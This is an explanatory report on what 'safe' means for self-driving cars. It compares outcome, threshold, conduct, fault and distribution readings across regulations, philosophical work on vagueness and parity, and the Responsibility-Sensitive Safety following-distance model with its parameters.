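# What "safe" means in a self-driving car, and how machine driving compares with human driving

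## What does it mean to call a driverless car safe?

A driverless car uses what engineers call an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated limits, while no human watches the road. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, already runs driverless taxis in American cities, and governments are writing rules for future vehicles. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for such systems. Manufacturers will have to show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

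Everyone involved agrees that driverless cars should be safe, but they agree much less on what "safe" means. The same car can be safe in one common sense and unsafe in another. Its makers must still decide how much danger to allow, because that decision affects, for example, how fast the car passes a row of parked vans.

### Who is doing the driving

Many ordinary cars can steer, brake and keep their distance on a motorway, but these are driver assistance features, and the human remains the driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 and classes only features at Levels 3 to 5 as an automated driving system (ADS), because only they perform the complete driving task. A Level 2 feature handles steering and speed together, but SAE (2022) tells the user that "You are driving", even with both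 feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the person is no longer driving but must take over when the system prompts. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 system would drive everywhere in all conditions.

The line between driver assistance and automated driving is less clear in practice than on paper. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that hands-off assistance lulls drivers into inattention while they remain fully responsible by law. The distinction still matters for judging safety. A crash under driver assistance involves both a machine and a human who should have been watching it, so crash figures for those features are weak evidence of how an automated driving system (ADS) drives alone.

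An ADS is designed to drive only on certain roads, in certain areas, and at certain speeds and in certain weather. Engineers call these operating limits its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighbourhood in good weather. A claim that an ADS is safe normally applies to driving within such limits. Koopman and Widen (2024) add in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a pilot can refuse to take off into a storm, but a car without a driver must itself recognise when it is about to leave its limits, and respond safely if events push it outside them.

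Inside the limits, an ADS works in stages, each using the output of the one before. On a residential street, for example, cameras, radar and often laser scanners might detect vans parked along one side, a ball, and two children playing on the pavement. Software turns the signals into a model of the scene. Prediction software then estimates where each child may be over the next few seconds and, in a good system, allows for a third child hidden from the sensors by a van. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software turns them into movements of the steering, brakes and motor. Planning and control together make up the controller.

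Better sensors and predictions give the controller a more accurate picture of the street, but they can't determine how large a chance of hitting a child is too large. People have to set that limit, either as a number or in some equivalent form.

### Risk, and why it never reaches zero

The phrase that dominates the field comes from engineering standards. In ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, safety is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk in turn is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and harm means physical injury or damage to people. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them and add up the results over everything that might go wrong:

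risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where p is the probability of an event and s its severity. Practice is cruder, and perhaps wiser. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 do not calculate a single value, according to O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications*; they estimate probability and severity separately, combine them with a judgement of how controllable the situation is, and use the resulting grade to look up how strict the design requirements must be. One reason for caution about the product is that very different dangers can share it. If a death counts as a thousand times worse than a broken wrist, then a one-in-a-million chance of the death equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of the wrist. Few people would regard those as the same problem. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from an American consumer group, includes a warning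 that either the likelihood or the consequence may make a risk unacceptable on its own.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), by engineers and a legal scholar in Germany, breaks the probability down further. The review treats a collision with a pedestrian as only a latent possibility until a car behaves dangerously near an actual pedestrian. The chance of harm then depends on how often the underlying flaw shows up, how long the car spends in places where it matters, and how likely someone is to prevent the harm in time. On the street with the vans, a company could therefore lower the risk by improving its software, routing cars around the street, or having them drive slowly enough that late braking still works.

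ISO 26262 covers breakdowns, such as a camera failing beside the vans. A companion standard, ISO 21448, applies the same definition of safety to the limits of working equipment, such as a camera's inability to see through a van, and to gaps in the designers' specification.

No design removes all risk of a collision. A hypothetical car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 5 metres from 20 km/h, and 2 metres from 10 km/h. If a child runs out 6 metres ahead, the car stops with a metre to spare at 20 km/h, but at 30 km/h it hits the child at roughly 24 km/h. Slowing down greatly reduces the danger, but a moving car always needs some distance to stop, and a child can always appear within that distance.

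Nolte and colleagues add that developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, and that extreme caution would destroy the mobility people want from a car. In *Automated vehicles*, a consultation on draft safety principles, Britain's Department for Transport (2026) also says it is unrealistic to expect zero collisions.

Calling a driverless car safe involves both a factual claim and a normative one. "This car injures people at rate r" is factual. It may be hard to establish, but it is true or false, and more miles of driving make the estimate better. "Rate r is acceptable" is normative because it concerns what people ought to accept, which no amount of driving can settle. The standard phrase "unreasonable risk" combines the two claims. ISO 26262 explains it as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which makes public morality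 part of a technical definition. Under UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) also defines what "safe" will mean in it, as Koopman and Widen point out.

### One street, five readings

This example uses invented figures and returns to the street with the vans and the children. Human drivers and an ADS have each made ten million passes down streets like it. The ADS drives at the speed limit of 30 km/h and has never broken a traffic rule. In each of its collisions with a child, the child ran out from between two vans. All the injuries, whether the driver was human or the ADS, are equally severe.

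| Injuries in ten million passes | Human drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 6 | 1 |
| Children on foot | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

Is the ADS safe? On the outcome reading, "safe" means causing less harm in total than the human driving it replaces. Seven is less than ten, so the answer is yes. This is the reading that companies tend to have in mind when they publish crash comparisons, and it has a respectable pedigree. A German ethics commission held that licensing is unjustifiable without a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving, in a guideline that Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019) reprints. (The same guideline opens by putting the protection of individuals above other utilitarian considerations, a part that gets quoted less.)

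On the threshold reading, a car is safe if no risk it creates exceeds what society accepts, regardless of how safely humans drive. This is the literal meaning of "absence of unreasonable risk". The ADS would be unsafe if society tolerated at most five injured children in ten million passes, but safe if the limit were eight. The table doesn't show which limit is right, and the ISO definition doesn't give a number.

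Someone who holds the conduct reading would hardly need the table, because "safe" here means driving as a careful and competent human would, whatever the outcome. The law sets that standard higher than the average motorist reaches. A driver who met it would presumably see the children, think about the gaps between the vans and slow well below the limit. The ADS did not, so its driving was unsafe even on the millions of passes when nobody ran out. Less comfortably, this reading also implies that an ADS that crept past at 10 km/h and still struck a child who leapt out a metre ahead would have driven safely.

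On the fault reading, a driverless car is safe if it is never to blame for a crash. The ADS kept to the speed limit and the children ran into the road, so under a legal rule based only on those facts, it is not at fault for injuring any of the six children. Under a rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, it might be at fault in all six collisions. Whether a car is safe in this sense therefore depends largely on local law.

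The last reading is the distribution reading, on which "safe" means that no group of road users bears an unfair share of the risk. Total harm fell by three injuries, but only people inside cars benefited, and children on foot became worse off. A change that reduces total harm but increases harm to some group is a risk transfer. Most people would probably call this one unfair, since the children don't benefit from the ride. How large a transfer would be tolerable is another normative question.

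The readings agree much of the time. A car that mounts the pavement fails all of them. They conflict in cases like the parked vans, and an engineer cannot resolve the conflict by making the car as timid as possible. One respondent to the British government's earlier call for evidence suggested that human drivers may become more aggressive around an automated car that seems too cautious. Slowing to a crawl would satisfy someone judging the car's conduct, but it might also tempt the driver behind to overtake beside the children.

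### Mixed readings in official texts

The law mixes different meanings of "safe". Nolte and colleagues examined UN, EU, German and British texts and found that none defines both "safety" and "risk". They studied only the wording, so their review does not show how officials apply the texts in practice. But developers have to rely on that wording when they design a car.

UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 systems, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, for Level 4, both treat safety as a threshold: a system must be free of unreasonable risk. Both explain unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", so the threshold depends on a model of how a good human driver behaves. The EU regulation also gives accident statistics as an example of an acceptance criterion, so safety can also be judged by outcomes.

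The German implementing regulation appears to set three different standards. One paragraph requires that the operation of an autonomous vehicle not "endanger the life and limb of persons". Taken literally, this requires zero risk, and Nolte and colleagues argue that it would technically prohibit the vehicles the regulation exists to permit. Another paragraph rules out only significant danger "beyond the general risk of an impact that is typical of local road traffic", so a vehicle as safe as local human drivers would comply. An annex requires test cases that can show safety is "increased compared to the safety of human-driven vehicles", so equal safety would not be enough. A court might reconcile these requirements, but developers have to make design choices, such as braking distance, years before any court rules.

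Nolte and colleagues judged Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the most consistent of the set. The Act says a vehicle travels safely if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard". Ministers must write the detailed principles so that automated vehicles at least match careful and competent human drivers, and so that road safety in Great Britain improves overall. The Act therefore covers both conduct and outcome. The ten draft principles that the Department for Transport published in June 2026 go further. One, on obeying traffic law, is close to the fault reading. Another, on safety for everyone, includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which is almost word for word the distribution reading.

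The department expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as such drivers, and that roads will become safer as a result. This may well be right, but it is an empirical prediction, and the department declined to set a numerical target partly because early fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant evidence.

The new UN rules contain the same mixture. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* lists as a central principle of the draft that an ADS must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote. The regulation on vehicle approvals will take longer. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and opened a six-month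 period before it counts as adopted, which fits the British department's expectation of early 2027.

Much of the choice will then fall to manufacturers. The rules rely more on safety cases, audited management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, and would not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could meet the same requirement with different arguments, and their cars could pass the same vans at different speeds.

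## Why can facts alone not settle what counts as safe?

Two companies whose cars pass the same vans at different speeds could drive more miles to learn how often each speed leads to an injury and how long each keeps traffic waiting. According to *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), that evidence would not be enough to settle which company chose correctly. The paper argues that "safe" is a vague word and that mathematical formalism alone cannot remove the vagueness. People have to deliberate about what an AI system is for and where it will operate before anyone can call it safe.

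"Formalism" is their term for the tools with which engineers describe a task to a machine. These include a mathematical model of the surroundings and an objective function, which scores outcomes so that the machine can look for the best one. Somebody has to decide what goes into the model and the score, and that choice can't be derived from the mathematics. Their paper is about AI systems in general and mentions autonomous vehicles only in passing, once as an example of physical danger and once to warn that a system tuned in simulation may fit details of the simulator that real streets lack. Most of the driving examples below are therefore this report's own applications of their argument.

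### A dispute that better facts would not end

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) use facial recognition as an example. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, used Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, to compare arrest photographs with the faces of members of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, which determines how sure the system must be before it reports a match, lower than Amazon recommends for such serious uses.

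Part of this dispute was factual. The ACLU didn't explain how it had built its set of photographs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much bias came from the pictures. But the two sides also wanted to protect different people. Amazon wanted to protect its customers, who were entitled to a tool that works as agreed when they follow the instructions. The ACLU wanted to protect anyone the police might wrongly identify, including people who had never agreed to anything. A better count of false matches would be useful to both sides, but it would not settle whose protection comes first. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that either one definition must take priority or both must be held to some consistent outside standard.

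The same disagreement could easily arise over a driverless car. Its maker might show that the car meets its specification within its operating limits, and a pedestrian might object that she was never consulted about that specification.

### One centimetre at a time

In philosophy, a word is vague if it has borderline cases and no clear point at which it stops applying. The classic example is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing a single grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if you keep removing grains, eventually no heap is left.

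Following distance works the same way. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a dry motorway, 60 metres behind another, a gap of a little over two seconds.

1. A gap of 60 metres is safe.
2. If a gap is safe, then a gap one centimetre shorter is also safe.
3. Therefore, after six thousand such steps, a gap of zero is safe.

The conclusion is absurd, but the second premise is hard to reject. Anyone who rejects it has to accept that shortening a safe gap by one particular centimetre makes it unsafe, and nobody can say which centimetre that is.

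Physics can give the gap a car needs to avoid hitting the one in front, but only after someone chooses how hard to assume each car brakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared and the one behind reacts in half a second. It then needs only the 14 metres it covers before it starts braking. If the car in front can brake at 8 and the one behind manages only 6, the gap has to be about 30 metres. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, but they will find that a few brake much harder than the rest. Someone then has to decide how rare a combination of hard braking, worn tyres and wet leaves must be before it can be left out of the calculation. Collision risk probably falls smoothly as the gap widens, so the data would not show where "safe" begins.

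A programmer still has to give the computer an exact minimum distance, such as 30 metres, or a formula that produces one. A gap of 29.99 metres then counts as too close. The code is precise, but that doesn't settle whether 30 metres was the right choice.

An arbitrary cut-off for what counts as a heap of sand would do little harm, but one for "safe" is more troublesome. "Safe", like "cruel" and "generous", is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Whoever sets a cut-off for "safe" is therefore also deciding which risks other people are asked to accept.

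### Why nobody can find the boundary

Philosophers disagree about why the crucial centimetre is so elusive. Dobbe and colleagues connect each of three explanations with an approach to designing AI.

Epistemicists hold that a precise boundary between safe and unsafe exists, but that we don't know where it is. On this view, the shortest safe gap might be exactly 31.47 metres, even if no one ever finds out. The view is counterintuitive and controversial among philosophers, but it suits engineers because more information can reduce ignorance. Designers can then turn to preference learning, which means inferring people's goals from what they do. Dobbe and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. A car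 designed this way might analyse the gaps that thousands of drivers leave, record when its passengers ask it to slow down, and adjust its driving.

Ontic incomparabilists think that a vague term has no exact boundary to find, so even someone who knew every fact about the universe could not show that a heap begins at one grain rather than the next. Dobbe and colleagues link this view with value pluralism, the belief that human values are many and have no common scale. For example, a short gap between cars fits more of them onto the road, while a long one makes a nervous passenger less afraid, and a pluralist may deny that these benefits can be measured against each other. The feedback that fits this view is refusal, in which the people affected reject a design as unsuitable. Some American cities did so when they banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. A town could similarly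 keep driverless cars off the street outside a school, though human drivers would still use it. Refusal protects concerns that the designer's scoring leaves out, but Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether refusal alone can lead to anything better.

Semantic indeterminists think a community's usage sets the boundary of a vague word. Persians and Romans could agree about the sand but set different minimum sizes for a heap, and drivers in one country may call a gap tailgating when drivers in another think it is ordinary. This view seems to imply that a designer should get the relevant community to agree on a definition and then build to it. Dobbe and colleagues call the feedback that goes with this approach "equitable outcomes" because their example is algorithmic fairness research, in which developers choose a statistical definition of fairness and check a system's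 results against it for different groups.

Lorry drivers and cyclists in the same town may use "too close" differently, and someone has to choose whose usage counts. Dobbe and colleagues therefore think that relying on usage only leaves the question to designers or to the people affected. They give as an example the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which allowed providers some discretion over the precise technical means of complying. The draft UN guidance on driverless cars also seems to leave the question to manufacturers.

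This sorting is rough. Mark Zuckerberg once said he was willing to bet that a mathematical law governs whom people care about. In 2020 Dobbe and colleagues used this remark to illustrate the semantic view, but a year later they used it to illustrate epistemicism, which it fits better. A design team might well hold all three views at once. It could treat stopping distance as an unknown fact, treat the meaning of "tailgating" as a matter of local usage, and doubt that anyone can put a number on a passenger's fear.

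### Caution and traffic flow

Dobbe and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Most people assume that if two things can be compared, one must be better than, worse than or as good as the other. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argued for a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she proposes that choices are hard when the options are on a par. On her account, a choice can be hard even if the chooser isn't ignorant of anything and the options can be compared.

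Suppose a self-driving car's controller has two settings for a 500-metre street lined with parked vans. On the cautious setting, the car drives at 15 km/h and takes 120 seconds, and on the brisk setting it drives at 25 km/h and takes 72. Engineers have measured everything that happens under each setting, including the crashes that follow when impatient drivers overtake. The cautious setting leads to slightly fewer injuries to children, while the brisk one delays fewer buses and ambulances. Even with these results, the town's planners can't say that either setting is better.

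Chang's small-improvement argument offers a way to test whether the cautious and brisk settings are equally good. If they are, the slightest improvement to one should make it better than the other. Suppose the engineers shorten the cautious journey by one second without making it less safe. The new cautious setting is clearly better than the old one, but few planners would say that one second makes it better than the brisk setting. If it doesn't, the original two settings were not equally good.

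Planners can readily compare caution with traffic flow when the differences are large. Almost anyone would rank the brisk setting above a crawl at 3 km/h, which takes ten minutes, and the cautious setting above a dash at 60. Chang's chaining argument uses comparisons like these to suggest that the cautious and brisk settings are comparable too. The planners can compare the crawl with the brisk setting. If the crawl's speed is raised a little at a time until it matches the cautious setting, it seems unlikely that any one small step would suddenly make the comparison impossible, so the cautious setting should also be comparable with the brisk one. If the two are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal, then they are on a par.

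Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this chain argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as the sorites exploits the vagueness of "heap". Chang has also agreed with a critic that the small-improvement argument is, on its own, consistent with mere vagueness. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, so it depends on ruling out ignorance and the other explanations one at a time. Against vagueness, Chang holds that an arbitrary ruling doesn't fully resolve a hard case, because the question of how the options really compare stays open. For example, if the planners tossed a coin between the settings, a parent on the street could still reasonably ask why the brisk one was chosen.

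A transport economist could put a price on a minute and on an injury, add up the costs, and pick the cheaper setting. But planners who couldn't agree on a setting would probably not agree on the prices either, because their disagreement was about how many minutes it is worth giving up to prevent a child's injury.

It may not matter much to the town whether Chang or Elson is right. If the settings are on a par, or if the comparison between them is merely vague, further measurement won't show which one to choose. The measurements did rule out the crawl and the dash, and the argument from vagueness doesn't show that the remaining range is wide. Even a narrow range can matter, though, because a fleet uses the chosen setting on every pass.

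Chang advises people facing options on a par to commit to one. By putting their will behind it, they can give themselves a reason for choosing it that they didn't have before. This advice is attractive for a would-be skydiver, who will bear the risk, but a company that commits to the brisk setting puts other people's children at risk. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that Chang wrote about a single chooser, and they say that a hard choice becomes political once it involves many people with different interests and unequal power.

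### Could a machine learn the answer?

The most serious objection to this argument is that a system could learn the answer from data. People trade safety against time whenever they drive, cross a road or let a child walk to school, and with enough data a system could infer the rates at which they do it. It could assign probabilities to many possible answers and ask people when it was unsure. Moral disagreement need not prevent this. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed ways to score how worthy of choice an option is when several moral theories seem plausible. If there turned out to be no sharp boundary, the system could still look for the setting that people minded least.

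Much of this work is close to expected utility theory, which assumes that preferences are complete: for any two options, a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent. Parity, if it exists, violates that assumption. A system that observed the planners' hesitation would have to record it as indifference or as noise. If it recorded indifference, a one-second improvement to one option would decide the result.

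Dobbe and colleagues give a broader reply, which distinguishes normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the machine has yet to learn it. Under normative indeterminacy, people have not settled on a standard, so there is nothing yet to learn. Dobbe and colleagues also worry that people's behaviour may give few useful signals, and that collecting more may require surveillance that people reasonably object to.

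Gilbert, one of the three, later applied the reply to driving in his doctoral dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021). He imagines an owner who teaches a car by demonstration how to merge, cross a four-way stop or pass a cyclist. The car imitates the owner, who responds with another demonstration, and they continue until the car has learned what the owner wants. Even if this succeeds completely and nobody gets hurt, the car has learned only one person's preferences about driving, and it isn't up to that person to decide what the road is for. Pedestrians and cyclists use roads too, and taxpayers pay for road repairs whether or not they drive. In one of Gilbert's examples, Houston might plan for fewer vehicles downtown to make the area more livable. Gilbert thinks citizens, not the cars' designers, are in a position to accept or reject such a plan.

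He considers letting a company such as Waymo give the demonstrations for its whole fleet, perhaps with official certification. That would add oversight, but he thinks it would still postpone the question of what roads are supposed to be.

A defender of preference learning could propose that the system learn from parents, cyclists and bus passengers as well as car owners. That would answer much of Gilbert's complaint, but the system would then need a rule for weighing the preferences of fifty commuters, who would each like to save 48 seconds, against those of one parent who thinks the saving isn't worth the danger. It could count everyone equally or give extra weight to whoever bears the risk. The system could ask everybody which rule they prefer, but it would need a rule for combining those answers too. At some point people have to adopt a procedure because they regard it as fair, which is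 close to what Dobbe and colleagues were asking for.

Data on past driving may also be a poor guide to streets that driverless cars have changed. Gilbert points out that the concept of jaywalking appeared only after cars had transformed the roads. He expects fleets to work more like stop signs than like individual drivers, because their shared behaviour will shape what everyone else does. If so, a large fleet's speed setting would be something like a traffic regulation, and a company's study of how people used to drive would be a weak reason to let it choose that setting.

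### Who should decide

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give the people affected by a system ways to shape it at each stage. For self-driving cars, those people would first help decide what the cars are for and whom the company has to consult. They would also have a say when engineers choose what the software can represent, since a controller can't give special weight to wheelchair users if its model has no category for them. Residents would help judge whether testing in a simulator or against a specification is adequate for their own streets. Once the cars are running, people would need ways to complain and get an answer.

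The channels should make room for dissent in particular. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as feedback that the specification itself may be wrong. A system that learns from averages is poorly suited to detecting such an error, because a lone objector looks like an outlier. If objections persist and no consensus emerges, they say, not building the system should remain an option.

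They also ask whether people have "exit", the ability to leave an arrangement, or "voice", the ability to change it. A passenger who dislikes one driverless taxi can hail another, but a pedestrian can exit only by avoiding the street, so her protection depends on voice. Dobbe and colleagues mention that Waymo was regularly publishing safety reports while residents of Phoenix, Arizona, were angry at it. One resident complained that "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test", an objection that better safety figures would not have answered.

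The public can help decide what counts as safe, even though it is reasonable to worry that they will judge risks badly. Engineers, who know more about brakes, can still settle technical questions such as braking distances. Non-experts can say who should bear a risk and what benefit would justify it, which can't be worked out from a crash rate alone. In workshops commissioned by the British government, members of the public raised accountability and access to the benefits as well as safety.

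Gilbert also suggests more concrete arrangements. A city could require companies to share data with public commissions and help pay for road repairs. A third party could set limits on how often a car may hit debris, and how much damage it may do, before it loses the right to use the street. Companies could also compete for licences to serve a neighbourhood, on terms the city could revise as it saw how traffic changed.

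The 2021 framework is conceptual, and Dobbe and colleagues do not test whether such channels produce safer systems. They acknowledge a tension between including enough people and reaching a workable set of requirements. Consultation may also favour residents who have free evenings and speak forcefully. The framework gives no rule for what to do if a town's parents and commuters have all been consulted and still disagree about how fast the car should go on the street with the vans, even though the car will need a speed either way.

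## How do written driving rules build a meaning of "safe" into the controller?

One way to set the car's speed is to write the rules of careful driving as mathematics and build them into the controller. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua made a well-known attempt at this for Mobileye, a self-driving technology company. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presents a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

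"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes written rules partly out of doubt that test driving could ever show a car to be safe. The paper puts the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumes that society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. It estimates that demonstrating the lower rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

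They wanted the car never to cause a crash and to be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They didn't promise that it would never crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the drivers around it from hitting it. This goal is mostly the fault reading of "safe". They took it from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

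Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express that duty as five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

A learner driver could make sense of this advice, but a computer needs distances and times.

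### The following distance

To avoid hitting anyone from behind, a car must leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. RSS defines the smallest safe gap as:

minimum gap = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
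- b_min is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for in the front car.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at b_max just as the rear car is speeding up, and the rear car keeps accelerating until its response time is over. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

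Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres while braking. The minimum gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

If the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may still accelerate for up to t seconds, at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

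Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that always responds properly never hits the car in front, provided the front car keeps to its own limit and doesn't reverse. The rear car starts in a safe situation. Each time the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response either restores the gap or stops the car before contact, so the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment.

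The model treats sideways movement similarly. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the correct response depends on which gap became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards another alongside it must stop moving sideways, and a car that closes in from behind must brake. The software works out the limits for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest. If everyone on the road did the same, there would be no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

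Other researchers have checked part of this by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, written in the theorem-proving program KeYmaera X, that cars following RSS don't collide in the lengthways direction. But the proof holds only if its assumptions do, so it doesn't rule out a collision if a real car brakes harder than b_max or a sensor misses that car altogether.

### What the parameters decide

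If b_min rises from 4 to 6 in the example, the minimum gap falls from 40.4 metres to 22.0. A gap of 30 metres then counts as safe instead of dangerous, even though the formula and the speeds are the same.

Some of this is ordinary engineering, since a car with good brakes on a dry road can stop in less space. But b_min also determines how rough the braking may be for passengers and how much warning the driver behind gets. IEEE (2022), an engineering standards body, notes that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping counts any braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. By that measure, the 22-metre gap relies on emergency braking, unlike the 40.4-metre gap.

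The shorter gap also lets more traffic through. If every car is 4.5 metres long and follows at the minimum gap, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,700 with the shorter one. Choosing a braking figure therefore involves the same trade-off between caution and traffic flow that the town's planners faced.

The choice of b_max affects both the required gap and who is to blame for a crash. Suppose b_min is 6 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s², and a car follows at the minimum gap of 22 metres. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 28 km/h despite responding properly. Under RSS the front driver is responsible, because she braked harder than b_max. If b_max had been 10 m/s², the minimum gap would have been 27 metres, and the rear car would be responsible for the same crash because it was following too closely.

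Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high b_max covers almost every real car but makes driving extremely defensive. If b_max were infinite, the software would treat every car ahead as stationary, and the first example would need a gap of 65.4 metres. The researchers argue that regulators should therefore set the parameters, because these amount to a list of what drivers may assume about one another. German rules already let a system assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only one other regulation that contained such assumptions, the UN one.

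IEEE published its own standard, IEEE 2846, that April. It describes common driving scenarios and lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must take into account in each. For a car following another vehicle, the list includes the hardest the vehicle ahead might brake. For a pedestrian at a crossing, it includes how fast she might move, how quickly she might change direction and how long she might take to respond. The crossing scenario also allows for people who cross against the signal. For people or vehicles hidden from view, the list includes how sharply they might accelerate along the road and across it.

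The standard covers only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition sets no minimum rate. In its slides, IEEE claims that IEEE 2846 is the only standard in the field to offer a framework for acceptable risk, but also states that the standard's methods for checking a model set no pass-or-fail criteria for a given scenario. The standard is useful because developers who follow it have to put a figure on each assumption, which other people can then challenge, but it doesn't specify which figures are acceptable.

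IEEE 2846 excludes errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to *WG*, the IEEE working group's page. The group has since produced an amendment to the standard and IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to choosing and validating the values.

Research alone can't determine the values either. A literature review by the working group found maximum pedestrian speeds of 1.8 metres per second for walking, 4.0 for jogging and 12.4 for running, which is about as fast as the best sprinters. If a car passes 1.5 metres from a row of parked vans, a child who walks out at 1.8 metres per second reaches the car's path in about 0.8 seconds. At 4.0 metres per second, the child reaches it in less than 0.4 seconds, before a car with a half-second response time has begun to brake. A developer who assumes that hidden children walk can therefore let the car pass the vans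 faster than one who assumes that they might run.

### Crashes without blame

Once the values are fixed, RSS assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to respond properly. One objection is that a car could be blameless in a crash it could easily have avoided. For example, a driver who sees someone running a red light but carries on because their own light is green is not driving safely.

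Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply with the fifth rule. If another road user has created a dangerous situation by not responding properly, and the car can escape by braking or swerving, it must do so. A car with a green light must also brake for one stuck in the junction if it has room. But the escape must stay within set limits on acceleration and respect the car's duties to everyone else nearby. The software plans the escape on the simple assumption that the other road user will carry on as before.

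This answers the objection for crashes that could be avoided at the last second, but not for those that a more cautious driver would have avoided only by slowing down earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately leave these out because they think a duty to avoid every crash could force cars to crawl everywhere. In one of their examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a zebra crossing as a car approaches on green. They say the car can drive at normal speed without slowing down for her, and is not responsible if she steps out when it is too late to stop.

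Many careful drivers would slow down if the person at the kerb were a small child chasing a ball. On the conduct reading, that is part of driving safely, even if the child would be to blame for stepping out. RSS is stricter on typical residential streets, where it gives pedestrians priority over cars. But it treats a child hidden behind a parked car much as it treats a hidden vehicle. The software may assume a limit on how fast the child moves sideways, and therefore that she won't suddenly cut in.

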